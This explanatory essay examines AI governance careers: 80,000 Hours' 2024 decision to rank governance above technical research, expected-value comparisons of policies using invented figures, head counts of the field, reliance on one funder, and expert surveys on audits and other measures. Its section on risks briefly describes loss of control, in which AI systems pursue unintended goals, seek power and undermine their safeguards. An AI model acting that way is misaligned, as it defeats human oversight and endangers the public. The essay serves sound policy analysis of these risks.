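# AI governance and coordination as a career: which institutional interventions are judged most promising, and why

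## What AI governance work is and how its options are compared

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. People in the field try to lower the risks of advanced AI by changing those rules or the bodies that make and enforce them. They work in Senate offices, think tanks, AI companies' policy teams, testing laboratories and summit delegations. Because time and money are limited, they have to choose between measures that differ greatly in what they would achieve and how likely anyone is to adopt them.

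Luke Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, defined the field as the "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions", inside and outside government, that shape how AI affects society. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. His definition is neutral about results, so a law that made AI more dangerous would still count as AI governance. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, defines the field partly by its purpose, as the study and shaping of such rules in ways that help the world choose what role advanced AI will have.

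Technical research is work on the AI systems themselves. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, 2021) described the central problem of this research as building systems that reliably do what their designers want, even once the systems are far more capable than the designers. Governance work changes what the people who build, sell and use models may do, must do, or find worth doing. The two kinds of work depend on each other, since a law that requires safety tests achieves little without valid tests, and a good safety method doesn't help if a company in a hurry skips it.

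80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes jobs that use technical skill to support policy, such as designing evaluations of dangerous capabilities or security standards for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It adds that officials in Washington often highly value the skills of people with fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science.

### Six kinds of work

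The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours divides AI governance into six kinds of work. In 2024, it ranked governance above technical research.

Government work covers posts in legislatures, regulators, national security, diplomacy and budgeting, where people write, fund and enforce rules. 80,000 Hours expects the US federal government to matter most, because it has jurisdiction over the leading developers and key parts of the chip supply chain. Policy researchers develop proposals by working out what a rule should require, whether it is lawful and enforceable, and who would support it. Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much of this research may prove useless, and its *AI policy and strategy research* adds that even after a policy passes, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular piece of research made a difference.

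People in industry work on the boards and policy teams of AI companies, which decide what to test for, how to protect models from theft and how far to cooperate with outsiders. Advocates and lobbyists press governments and companies from outside, which may provoke a backlash or split public opinion. Auditors and evaluators check companies and their models. In early 2023, for example, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. International coordination means building trust and agreements between countries, especially the United States and China, and perhaps one day creating a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

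The boundaries between the six are loose, and people cross them often. Where the shortage lies matters more when choosing among them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation (getting the details right, drafting language that holds up, steering it past rival agencies) is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas.

### The risks, and the models that pose them

Four risks come up repeatedly as reasons for doing this work, and *All our research*, 80,000 Hours' index of its publications, lists each under its own heading.

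Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours describe the usual path to it: systems develop long-term goals that nobody wanted, seek power to pursue them, and undermine the safeguards meant to contain them. In catastrophic misuse, a person or group deliberately uses a capable model to do mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Concentration of power is the danger that a small group uses AI to take or keep control of a country. AI could make this easier by doing work for which rulers have always needed many people's cooperation. Conflict between states covers wars that AI makes more likely and races in which rivals drop precautions to stay ahead. Muehlhauser gives the example of a narrow system that automates part of nuclear command and control and causes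 an unintended war, a scenario he hopes is very unlikely.

Which measures a person favors depends partly on which of these risks worries them most. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to employers in the field, advises readers to start with a particular risk and then identify policy levers that address it, such as liability rules, export controls or safety evaluations. A measure can also lower one risk while raising another. Confining the most capable models to two or three trusted companies would probably make misuse harder, but it would also give those companies a great deal of power.

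Many rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of capacity.

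Compute is a rough sign of capability because developers have improved models largely by scaling, which means running existing methods with more computing power and data. It is also easier to administer, since a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas dangerous capabilities show up only in tests. But as methods improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models ends up covering the wrong ones.

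### A yardstick for interventions

Advisers and funders who compare whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming, usually look at three things. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability") is how much progress an added unit of effort would buy. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three multiply together, roughly like this:

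good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra person)

The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the one on the left. The last factor captures neglectedness, because one recruit enlarges a field of 100 people by 1% but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01%. To keep the numbers manageable, the advisers score each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference, and add the scores. They regard a gap of three points or less as a close call. Three points is about a thirtyfold difference, so the method is much too coarse to determine whether a bill deserves more effort than a treaty.

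A single policy needs a different breakdown, because lawmakers either pass it or they don't. Giving What We Can's *Political change* names two quantities that a donor to advocacy would have to know: how valuable success would be, and how far the donation raises the chance of it. Applied to a person's work rather than a donation, and with the chance of success written out separately, that gives a usable yardstick:

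expected value of one more person's work = chance of adoption × cut in risk if the measure takes effect and holds × part of that chance that one more person adds

Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing, and would have a 19.8% chance without one particular staffer. That staffer adds 0.2 percentage points, a hundredth of the bill's total chance. Options are compared by expected value, so a small chance of a large benefit can count as much as a smaller benefit that is certain. 80,000 Hours likewise scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it.

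Policy advocates use similar formulas. *From instinct to systematic prioritisation* (Vegard Beyer, 2026) describes how the organisation Future Matters multiplies impact, feasibility, neglectedness and fit with the team's skills, then divides by the effort required. Its staff apply the method to AI governance as well as climate policy. They score feasibility separately for proposal, committee, adoption and implementation, which is sensible because a measure can pass one stage and fail at the next. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing advocacy* offers another way to judge the chance of adoption, using nine conditions for a successful campaign, including a mobilised public and powerful insiders who champion the cause.

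One person's contribution is harder to estimate. *Informational lobbying*, a literature review, reports 85% confidence that this kind of lobbying can shift policy from where it would otherwise have gone. That is a reason to think one person's contribution is above zero, but it doesn't help much in estimating how large it is.

The table applies the yardstick to two measures, and all its numbers are invented. The weak measure is a rule that requires companies to report their safety tests, and the strong one is a law that forbids them to train frontier models without a licence. Cuts in risk are in percentage points, so a cut of 3 would lower a 10% risk of catastrophe to 7%.

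| Invented case | Chance of adoption | Cut in risk | Part one more person adds | Expected cut per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 60% | 0.2 | 1/1,000 | 0.00012 |
| Licensing law | 2% | 3 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 |
| Licensing law after a serious accident | 5% | 3 | 1/1,000 | 0.00015 |
| Licensing law with fewer people already on it | 2% | 3 | 1/200 | 0.00030 |

The licensing law would cut risk fifteen times as much as the reporting rule, but the rule is thirty times as likely to pass, so its expected benefit is twice as large. The order reverses if the law's chance of passing rises above 4%, which could happen if an accident opens a policy window, a short period in which a government is unusually ready to act. It also reverses if so few people work on the law that each newcomer adds enough to make up the difference. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance in politics,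 so such a ranking deserves trust only when the gap between the options is wide.

### Harm and reversibility

Comparing interventions by how much they would reduce risk must allow for the possibility that some might increase it. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad, in addition to doubt about whether it can be reached.

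A footnote in the post's original Open Philanthropy version compares two hypothetical grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, for an expected benefit of 40 units. The second has the same 40% chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which lowers the expected benefit to 20 units and doubles the cost per expected unit from $25,000 to $50,000. Muehlhauser added that he had encountered this kind of doubt about possible harm more often with governance grants than with grants for technical research, which is a point in favour of technical research.

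It is also a reason to be cautious about anyone's favourite policy. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals (aims such as "secure model weights", which are broader than a project but narrower than "reduce AI risk") with experienced people in the field. There were very few goals they agreed would do more good than harm, and they disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely. Researchers have since surveyed larger groups of experts about such goals.

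In the invented example, suppose the licensing law has a one in four chance of backfiring and raising risk by 3 points instead of lowering it by 3. The average reduction falls from 3 points to 1.5. Even after the accident, the law's expected value per person is only 0.000075, so the reporting rule again has the higher expected value.

The other correction is for measures that are hard to undo. 80,000 Hours points out that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report or changing a company's practice. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (posting as zdgroff, 2023), tracked more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. Chance plays a large part in a vote decided by a couple of points, so comparing narrow wins with narrow losses is close to an experiment. A hundred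 years later, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The explanation that best fits the data is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over.

The longer a policy lasts, the more good or harm it does, as John Halstead noted in a comment on the post. If legislators could quickly repeal a licensing law that turned out badly, so that it did 0.4 points of damage instead of 3, its average cut would rise from 1.5 to 2.15. But making a law easy to repeal also makes it easier to lose when it works.

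It is doubtful how far the referendum figures apply to AI. Freitas-Groff found hints that policies with more room for negotiation persist less, and warned that a policy can stay in force for decades after it has stopped mattering. Something similar happened with American opioid legislation. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the threat had moved to illegally produced fentanyl. AI changes faster than the drug trade, so AI policies may become outdated sooner.

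These considerations lead to four questions about any intervention. How would it lower risk? Can it be adopted? Once adopted, did it last and did it work? What did individuals contribute?

Muehlhauser's favourite precedent comes from outside AI and is unusually well documented. The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 paid to dismantle and secure the collapsing Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal, so that warheads and materials would not reach terrorists or hostile states. Senator Sam Nunn recalled that a consensus formed within three or four weeks. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Two foundations had paid for a report by Ash Carter and others. Carter briefed the senators on it, then stayed behind with three of their staff to draft the bill. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect", but by Carter's own later account, the senators and their staff were already working on a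 similar scheme when he arrived.

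## Why 80,000 Hours put governance above technical research in 2024

In 2021, people who wanted to work on AI governance had trouble finding out what to aim for. That July, Luke Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough governance grants worth making. He described three bottlenecks, each of which made the others harder to overcome.

The field was short of people. Open Philanthropy judged this work by its effect on the very long-term future, an outlook called longtermism, and Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world put that first. Far fewer had the skills for AI policy, so most of the grants went to people who did not share the outlook. To choose those grants well, Open Philanthropy had to know which goals were useful, but experienced people agreed on hardly any that would do more good than harm. Research might have identified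 more, but Muehlhauser found it difficult to define projects on that question that people without a longtermist outlook could do well, which left the research to the same small group.

His career advice followed from this. If nobody knows which goal is right, spending years pushing one of them may waste effort or do damage, but skills, contacts and a good reputation are useful whichever goal turns out to be right. He suggested preparing for what he called "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years when people would make the most important decisions about advanced AI. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. The decision-makers would be technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, AI companies with a lot of computing power, and perhaps some chip firms. Someone who had earned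 trust in one of these governments or companies could act once the goals became clearer.

The plan works only if the goals become clear before the decisions have to be made. Muehlhauser warned that several people, himself included, had tried to clarify them for years without much success. A commenter, weeatquince, thought that almost nobody had tried, because there was little sign of basic steps such as listing the plausible goals or planning for different scenarios. If weeatquince was right, people hadn't agreed on goals because little work had been done, so the lack of agreement was less discouraging than it looked.

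### From the 2021 review to the swap

80,000 Hours was giving similar advice. Co-founder Benjamin Todd (2021) posted its review of the field, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, that November. The organization advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning the issues, meeting people and doing research before pushing any specific proposal. It considered governance as important as technical research and more neglected. It estimated that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with "a handful" of people working on strategy or long-term policy.

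By the advisers' own formula, a field that is as important as another and more neglected should rank higher unless progress in it is harder. Yet in April 2024 80,000 Hours still listed technical research first and governance second. Presumably the advisers doubted that one more person in governance could get much done, which would fit Muehlhauser's account of a field without agreed goals.

Politicians became much more interested in AI governance in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *What recent events mean for AI governance career paths*, published that August, cited Senator Richard Blumenthal's call for a regulatory agency, the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from leading companies, and similar moves in Britain, the European Union and China. 80,000 Hours also published a new career review, *AI governance and policy* (Fenwick, 2023). The condensed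 version, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, conceded that few concrete public proposals were ready for adoption. It still advised people early in their careers to build career capital instead of aiming for a particular job.

In March 2024, 80,000 Hours published *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, in which its advisers told people with technical training that they might be underrating what they could do in policy. The advisers admitted that their long-standing praise for technical research had sometimes given these readers the impression that it was the main path open to them. Five months later, governance and technical research swapped places on the list.

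### The reasons for the swap

The advisers announced the change at the end of August 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*. They gave nine reasons but did not estimate how much better governance had become as a career choice.

About half of 80,000 Hours' reasons concern demand for people. Experts were excited about technical governance, and people with strong technical records were choosing governance because they thought they could do more there. Jobs that shape policy inside AI companies had turned out to matter. The number of governance roles was growing especially fast, in a field still less developed than technical research. These claims about the labour market would be wrong if good candidates were already queueing for the important posts, or if the people who switched found that they achieved less than before. Vacancies alone prove little, since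 an organisation can advertise jobs that accomplish nothing. The switches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people who read the same forums and consult the same advisers may be copying one another.

A shortage of people in governance also favours governance only if technical research doesn't have an equally bad one, and both fields were short of people within months of the 2024 swap. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported far more open roles in technical governance than people qualified to fill them. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that by early 2025 the main bottlenecks in technical safety research were funding and talent. Better AI systems had made safety experiments easier, and the field no longer lacked useful lines of research.

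The advisers also thought governments were readier to act than they had been a few years earlier, citing international summits, controls on chip exports, President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act. That readiness can change within a couple of years, and the record since then is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a year later the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole in the chip controls. Someone choosing a job needs to know how ready a government is to adopt the particular measure they would work on, which they can't learn from a general judgment about governments.

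The advisers saw companies opposing rules meant to reduce risk, and inferred that sensible policy needed more advocates. The opposition is easy to confirm from companies' lobbying, but the inference is harder to support because opposition also makes success less likely. If opposition cuts a bill's chance of passing from 60% to 20%, one more advocate is worth as much as before only if that person accounts for three times as large a share of the remaining chance. That may well happen when a few votes decide the outcome, but not when the companies would win whether ten people or a hundred opposed them.

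Governance can also address a wider range of risks. Besides loss of control, the main concern of technical research, it can deal with deliberate misuse, the possible suffering of digital minds, and regimes that use AI to make themselves permanent. The advisers thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these other risks make up most of the danger. They have since moved further in that direction. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' homepage, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, ranked extreme concentration of power second among the world's problems, behind AI systems that seek power.

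Good evidence that loss of control accounts for nearly all the risk would refute this claim about scale. So would showing that technical work deals with the other dangers equally well, for example by making models that reliably refuse to help build weapons or that thieves cannot steal. The field as a whole covers five risks, but a staffer drafting one rule works on only one or two of them, so the field's breadth doesn't make that staffer five times as useful.

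The remaining reasons are about why good technical research would not be enough. Somebody has to make sure that competing companies all use the safety methods it produces. If the methods aren't ready, governments or companies may have to slow development to give researchers more time. This argument assumes that companies would not adopt the methods voluntarily, but they might if safer models were also better products. Even if they wouldn't, governance work also depends on technical research, since extra time helps only if researchers use it well. That is a reason to have both kinds of work, but it doesn't show which needs the next recruit more.

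The decision to put governance above technical research depends mostly on the claims about demand and timing, which are also the claims most likely to go out of date.

### How neglected the field still is

Judging from organisations' websites, about 500 people worked full time on the non-technical side of AI safety in September 2025, at 45 organisations. The technical side had about 620 people at 68 active organisations. Estimates for 2022 were about 100 people on the non-technical side and 300 on the technical side. The table compares how neglected the two sides are by showing, in round numbers, how much one new person enlarges each.

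| Year | People, technical | People, non-technical | One newcomer adds, technical | One newcomer adds, non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 0.17% | 0.20% |

In 2022 the technical research field was three times as large as the governance field, so one more person increased governance by three times the percentage. By 2025 technical research was only 1.2 times as large. On the advisers' logarithmic scale, governance's neglectedness score fell by about 1.4 points over those three years, and technical research's fell by about 0.6. Both changes are small for such a coarse method, but most of governance's advantage in neglectedness was gone about a year after 80,000 Hours ranked it above technical research.

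The head counts are rough, and they err in both directions. They leave out academics who work on safety without calling it that. The governance count also includes people who mostly do other work. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. If only half of the 500 governance people work on the risks of advanced AI, a newcomer adds 0.4%, and governance is again more than twice as neglected, provided that the technical count isn't inflated to the same degree. The growth is probably real. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, although some of them may have relabelled existing work.

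Five hundred people is still very few compared with most professions, so AI governance can fairly be called neglected relative to a career like corporate law. But neglectedness has become a weak argument for choosing governance over technical research, and it was already weakening when the advisers used it. The advisers may still have been right about particular jobs, since a field can double its research staff and have nobody who understands both chip design and export law.

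### What 80,000 Hours has advised since the swap

In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to put nearly all its new effort into AI. It had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept producing advice about other causes. Its staff now thought that by 2030 companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They also saw a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. They described the decision as a bet that might fail. One commenter objected that no other organisation could easily replace 80,000 Hours as a trusted adviser on many causes, and that people working on nuclear and pandemic risks would need good advice whatever happened with AI.

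The point about laws and norms favors governance in particular. If policies tend to stay in force once adopted, as they did after close referendums in American states, then people who are present when lawmakers write the first rules will have influence that later arrivals lack. This also changes the advice Muehlhauser gave in 2021, which was to prepare for a decisive period that might be decades away. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2024 that people consider plans that would have an effect sooner. Much of the disagreement about how to start a governance career is about when general AI will arrive. Someone who expects it by 2030 has little use for a career that reaches its first senior post in 2035, but if it arrives in 2045, the people who hurried will have less standing at the decisive time.

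By 2026 the advisers had also split their general review into separate ones on the US government, policy research and technical governance. The list of careers changed with it. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* opened with six paths labelled "Key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
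- technical governance

Most of the others followed in alphabetical order, so the list was no longer a strict ranking. Technical research did not have the label, but neither did policy research or work in the US government. 80,000 Hours still listed governance first and technical research second in its site menu that month.

The top of the new list suggests that the advisers now worry most about who will fill the jobs and fund them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that an hour of good recruiting and training can lead to many hours of direct work by others. That argument doesn't favor governance over technical research, or the reverse, since recruits may go into either. Governance as a whole no longer ranks clearly first, and the part of it that the advisers single out is the one closest to technical research.

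### Ideas and implementation

The new reviews also put more emphasis on implementation within governance. In 2023 the advisers had complained that few proposals were ready to adopt. In its 2026 review of work in the US government, 80,000 Hours argued that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. An idea matters only once a member of Congress puts it into a bill or a regulator turns it into an enforceable rule, and officials often defer to junior staff who know the details.

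The advisers' best example is chip exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chips above a certain level of performance. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. Almost everyone in Washington agreed on the rule's goal, but the rule fell short because of a technical detail.

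That may not have been a failure of implementation. Nvidia obeyed the rule as written, and officials who better understood how to define a powerful chip would have written a different one. The opioid laws, which the advisers also use as a warning, are an even less clear case, because carefully drafted and energetically enforced prescription rules would have done little about illegal fentanyl. The distinction between ideas and implementation depends a good deal on whether a rule's design counts as part of the idea.

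The advisers' own account of policy research contains evidence that ideas matter. In 2019, when AI policy was still a niche subject, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, started work on export controls. When the government needed expertise a few years later, they had it ready, and they testified to Congress on how useful such controls might be. 80,000 Hours concludes that people need to develop policies before anyone knows exactly which risks those policies will have to address.

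The claim about implementation is most convincing where people already agree on a goal, as they did with chips. Elsewhere, Muehlhauser's old problem comes first, because a skilled official who carries out a harmful policy does more damage than an unskilled one. The claim would be wrong if well-drafted and well-staffed measures kept failing because their aims were wrong. The claim also comes from the review that the advisers say they investigated in less depth than the reviews of policy research and technical governance.

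### Who pays for the advice

80,000 Hours acknowledges that it depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *Our donors*, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million by January 2026. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, had given between £1 million and £2 million. The grants listed by Open Philanthropy include $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025, both from a budget for increasing the number of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

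The same funder pays for much of the field that 80,000 Hours recommends. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses from public information, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest AI safety funder, with about $400 million in 2025, followed by Longview Philanthropy with $60 million. 80,000 Hours lists Coefficient Giving among the top organisations to work for in both policy research and technical governance. When it announced the swap, it also pointed readers to a post in which Open Philanthropy described the governance talent it wanted.

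None of this shows that the funding caused the ranking. The funder also supports technical research, and it raised that spending from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, just after 80,000 Hours had moved governance to the top. If the funding biases the advice, it more probably does so on whether AI risk deserves so many people's careers, which the two sides of the field don't dispute.

Agreement between the advisers and the funder counts for less than it would if they were independent. The experts the advisers consult may well work at organisations that depend on the same grants, so one group's enthusiasm can easily come back to it as apparent confirmation from the others. The advisers are well informed and have a wide view of the job market, so their ranking is a good reason to consider governance seriously, but it is a poor way to choose between two actual job offers. When they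 announced the swap, they wrote that technical research would "easily be many people's best option" if the work suited those people.

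## What experts chose in surveys from 2022 to 2026

Luke Muehlhauser had found little agreement on intermediate goals. Since late 2022, researchers have put similar questions to larger groups of experts and found a good deal of agreement, especially about what AI companies should do. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. Experts rank a measure near the top when they imagine a competent government enforcing it, and near the bottom when they judge whether any government will adopt it.

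Open Philanthropy commissioned the first of these surveys. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it had reason to think knew the field, and 107 replied. It listed 53 intermediate goals and asked how respondents would feel about money going to each. It also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their overall plan for how humanity might manage the arrival of very powerful AI and get good long-term results. Rethink Priorities shares the results only with people who request access and agree to its conditions on sharing them, so only the survey's design is public. A member of the team later regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that created opportunities for new policy.

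In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 experts responded, taking a median of 11 minutes. On average, 85.2% somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for each of seven practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits, in which a body outside the company checks its models.

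Experts agreed least with practices that would involve a company's rivals or hold the company back. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), pre-deployment risk assessment averaged 1.9 and notifying other labs averaged 0.4, though every practice averaged above 0. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2%, with the statement that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability, followed by 15.4% for letting labs scrutinise one another.

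Respondents agreed with nearly every statement, so the survey is a poor guide to priorities. They did not have to choose between practices or say what a company should give up to pay for them. The researchers also took many of the statements from things the companies already did or had said they would do, which made some agreement likely. That may be why people who worked at the companies agreed more (1.54 on average) than academics (1.16). The survey is good evidence that, by 2023, few people in this circle objected in principle to outside audits. It does not show how experts would rank audits against other ways to spend effort, or whether they would want a law to require them.

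### The disagreement over audits

A survey published in November 2024 dealt with measures that governments might impose. In it, 76 specialists rated 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three measures stood out:

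- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- third-party audits of models before deployment
- risk assessments before deployment

All three had agreement ratings above 60% in each of four risk areas. More than 40% of the specialists included them in their preferred combination of measures.

A few months later, in January and February 2025, a panel of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy, assembled by the research institute RAND, judged 11 categories of measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt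 comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

RAND ran three rounds of the Delphi method, which gathers considered judgments from a group of experts who never meet. In each round, the experts fill in a questionnaire anonymously. Between rounds they receive a summary of the group's answers, and they can change their own if it gives them reason to. Anonymity keeps a famous name or a forceful speaker from dominating, and repeating the questionnaire shows which disagreements remain once people know what others think. The method doesn't guarantee that the group is right, since people may move towards the majority simply because it is the majority.

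The method is also less reliable when people drop out. By the end, RAND's experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. RAND gives the size of the panel as 24, but a digest of the report, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), gives it as 16. If 16 is the number who finished, a third of the panel dropped out, and the feasibility scores could have fallen because the optimists left, even if nobody changed their mind.

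The apparent contradiction over audits comes mostly from differences in the questions. Respondents to the 2024 survey were told to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen, so by "feasible" they meant technically feasible. RAND's experts had to consider whether anyone would adopt a measure, and they did so in the weeks around President Trump's inauguration, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI.

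The 2024 respondents were in effect estimating how much each intervention would cut risk if adopted, while RAND's panel also had to consider the chance of adoption. One person could give both answers without contradicting themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requiring audits would cut risk by 1 percentage point and has a 5% chance of passing, while a disclosure scheme would cut it by 0.1 points and has a 60% chance of being adopted. The audits would cut risk ten times as much once in force, but their expected cut is 0.05 points, compared with 0.06 for the disclosure scheme.

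The 2024 ratings also depend on the assumption of competent oversight. If half of all audit laws ended up with auditors who missed everything important, the audit law's expected cut would fall to 0.025 points, less than half that of the disclosure scheme. So the ratings are best read as estimates of what these measures could achieve under a good regulator, and a real one would probably achieve less.

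The difference in questions probably doesn't explain everything, and some real disagreement about audits may remain. RAND's experts were unsure about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories, so some may have thought compulsory audits were a bad idea even if Congress would vote for them. (ThinkTankWeekly reports that they rated nearly every category as desirable, which seems to conflict with RAND's own summary.)

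Experts can also support audits but oppose making them mandatory. A voluntary safety standard, of the sort RAND's panel preferred, could well include an outside audit. Schuett and colleagues had sketched a path in which companies try out different practices, the best ones become formal standards, and legislators eventually write those standards into law. If that happens, someone who spent 2025 building a voluntary audit scheme was also working towards a mandatory one. But a voluntary scheme could also make a mandate less likely, since a company that already pays an auditor it chose can argue that no law is needed.

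In Europe, experts were much more hostile to voluntary measures. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and others in mid-2024, around the time the EU's AI Act became law. In the second of two rounds, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One respondent cited Britain, where AI companies had promised early access for testing but, the respondent said, failed to provide it.

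The contrast with RAND arises partly because the Europeans already had a law, so its chance of adoption no longer mattered and attention shifted to whether it would work. When the researchers asked what would keep the AI Act from going out of date, respondents scored enforcement resources highest, with 84% considering it important that the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models) and national authorities have enough of them. Technical features of the law, such as a definition of AI broad enough to cover future systems, scored lower.

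On measures that nobody had adopted yet, the Europeans' views were more like those of RAND's panel. Among the Europeans, 86% thought robust global governance through treaties or international bodies was desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely and 37% thought it unlikely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap".

The sample is small, and hardly anyone in it worked in industry, which probably explains some of the hostility to self-regulation. The researchers used a Policy Delphi, a variant meant to map disagreements instead of settling them. They let newcomers join the second round and did not show participants the full results of the first. Only 12 people answered both rounds, so the study can't show how opinions changed.

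### How much the measures would reduce risk

Experts who agree that a measure is effective may disagree about how effective it is. For example, two experts may both strongly favour incident reporting, while one expects it to halve a risk and the other expects it to reduce that risk by a tenth.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from late 2025, 272 experts gave probabilities. They considered 24 kinds of risk under two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carried on as before, and the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. In the second, companies and governments made "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Five of the risks still stayed above 10%:

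- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- inequality and unemployment
- environmental harm

None of the 24 fell below 5%.

If these estimates are roughly right, moderate measures would bring 13 risks below the 10% line and leave five above it. Three of those five are among the main reasons people go into AI governance. This complicates RAND's advice to concentrate on what can happen without the federal government, because the measures that are easiest to adopt may leave the worst risks largely in place. If so, a person might do better to work on a stronger measure, even if its chance of success is small.

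The probabilities are less extreme than they may seem, because the definition of a catastrophe included not only a million deaths but also $100 billion in damage, which a single hurricane can cause, and the collapse of democratic norms. The experts also judged the mitigations as a package, so we can't tell from their answers whether audits or incident reports would reduce the risks most. MIT's team concluded that voluntary action by developers would not be enough, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors. The panel's ratings lend this some support, since the experts held developers and governance bodies mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. The researchers went beyond these ratings when they argued for binding rules.

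*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a narrower study from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to meeting the yardstick. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about what language models could do and which safeguards were in place. The difference between a forecast with a safeguard and one without it is the estimated reduction in risk from that safeguard. These estimates are still guesses about a rare event, but a funder can use them to compare safeguards, which is hard to do with two measures that 98% of experts like.

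### Support for regulation and expectations of it

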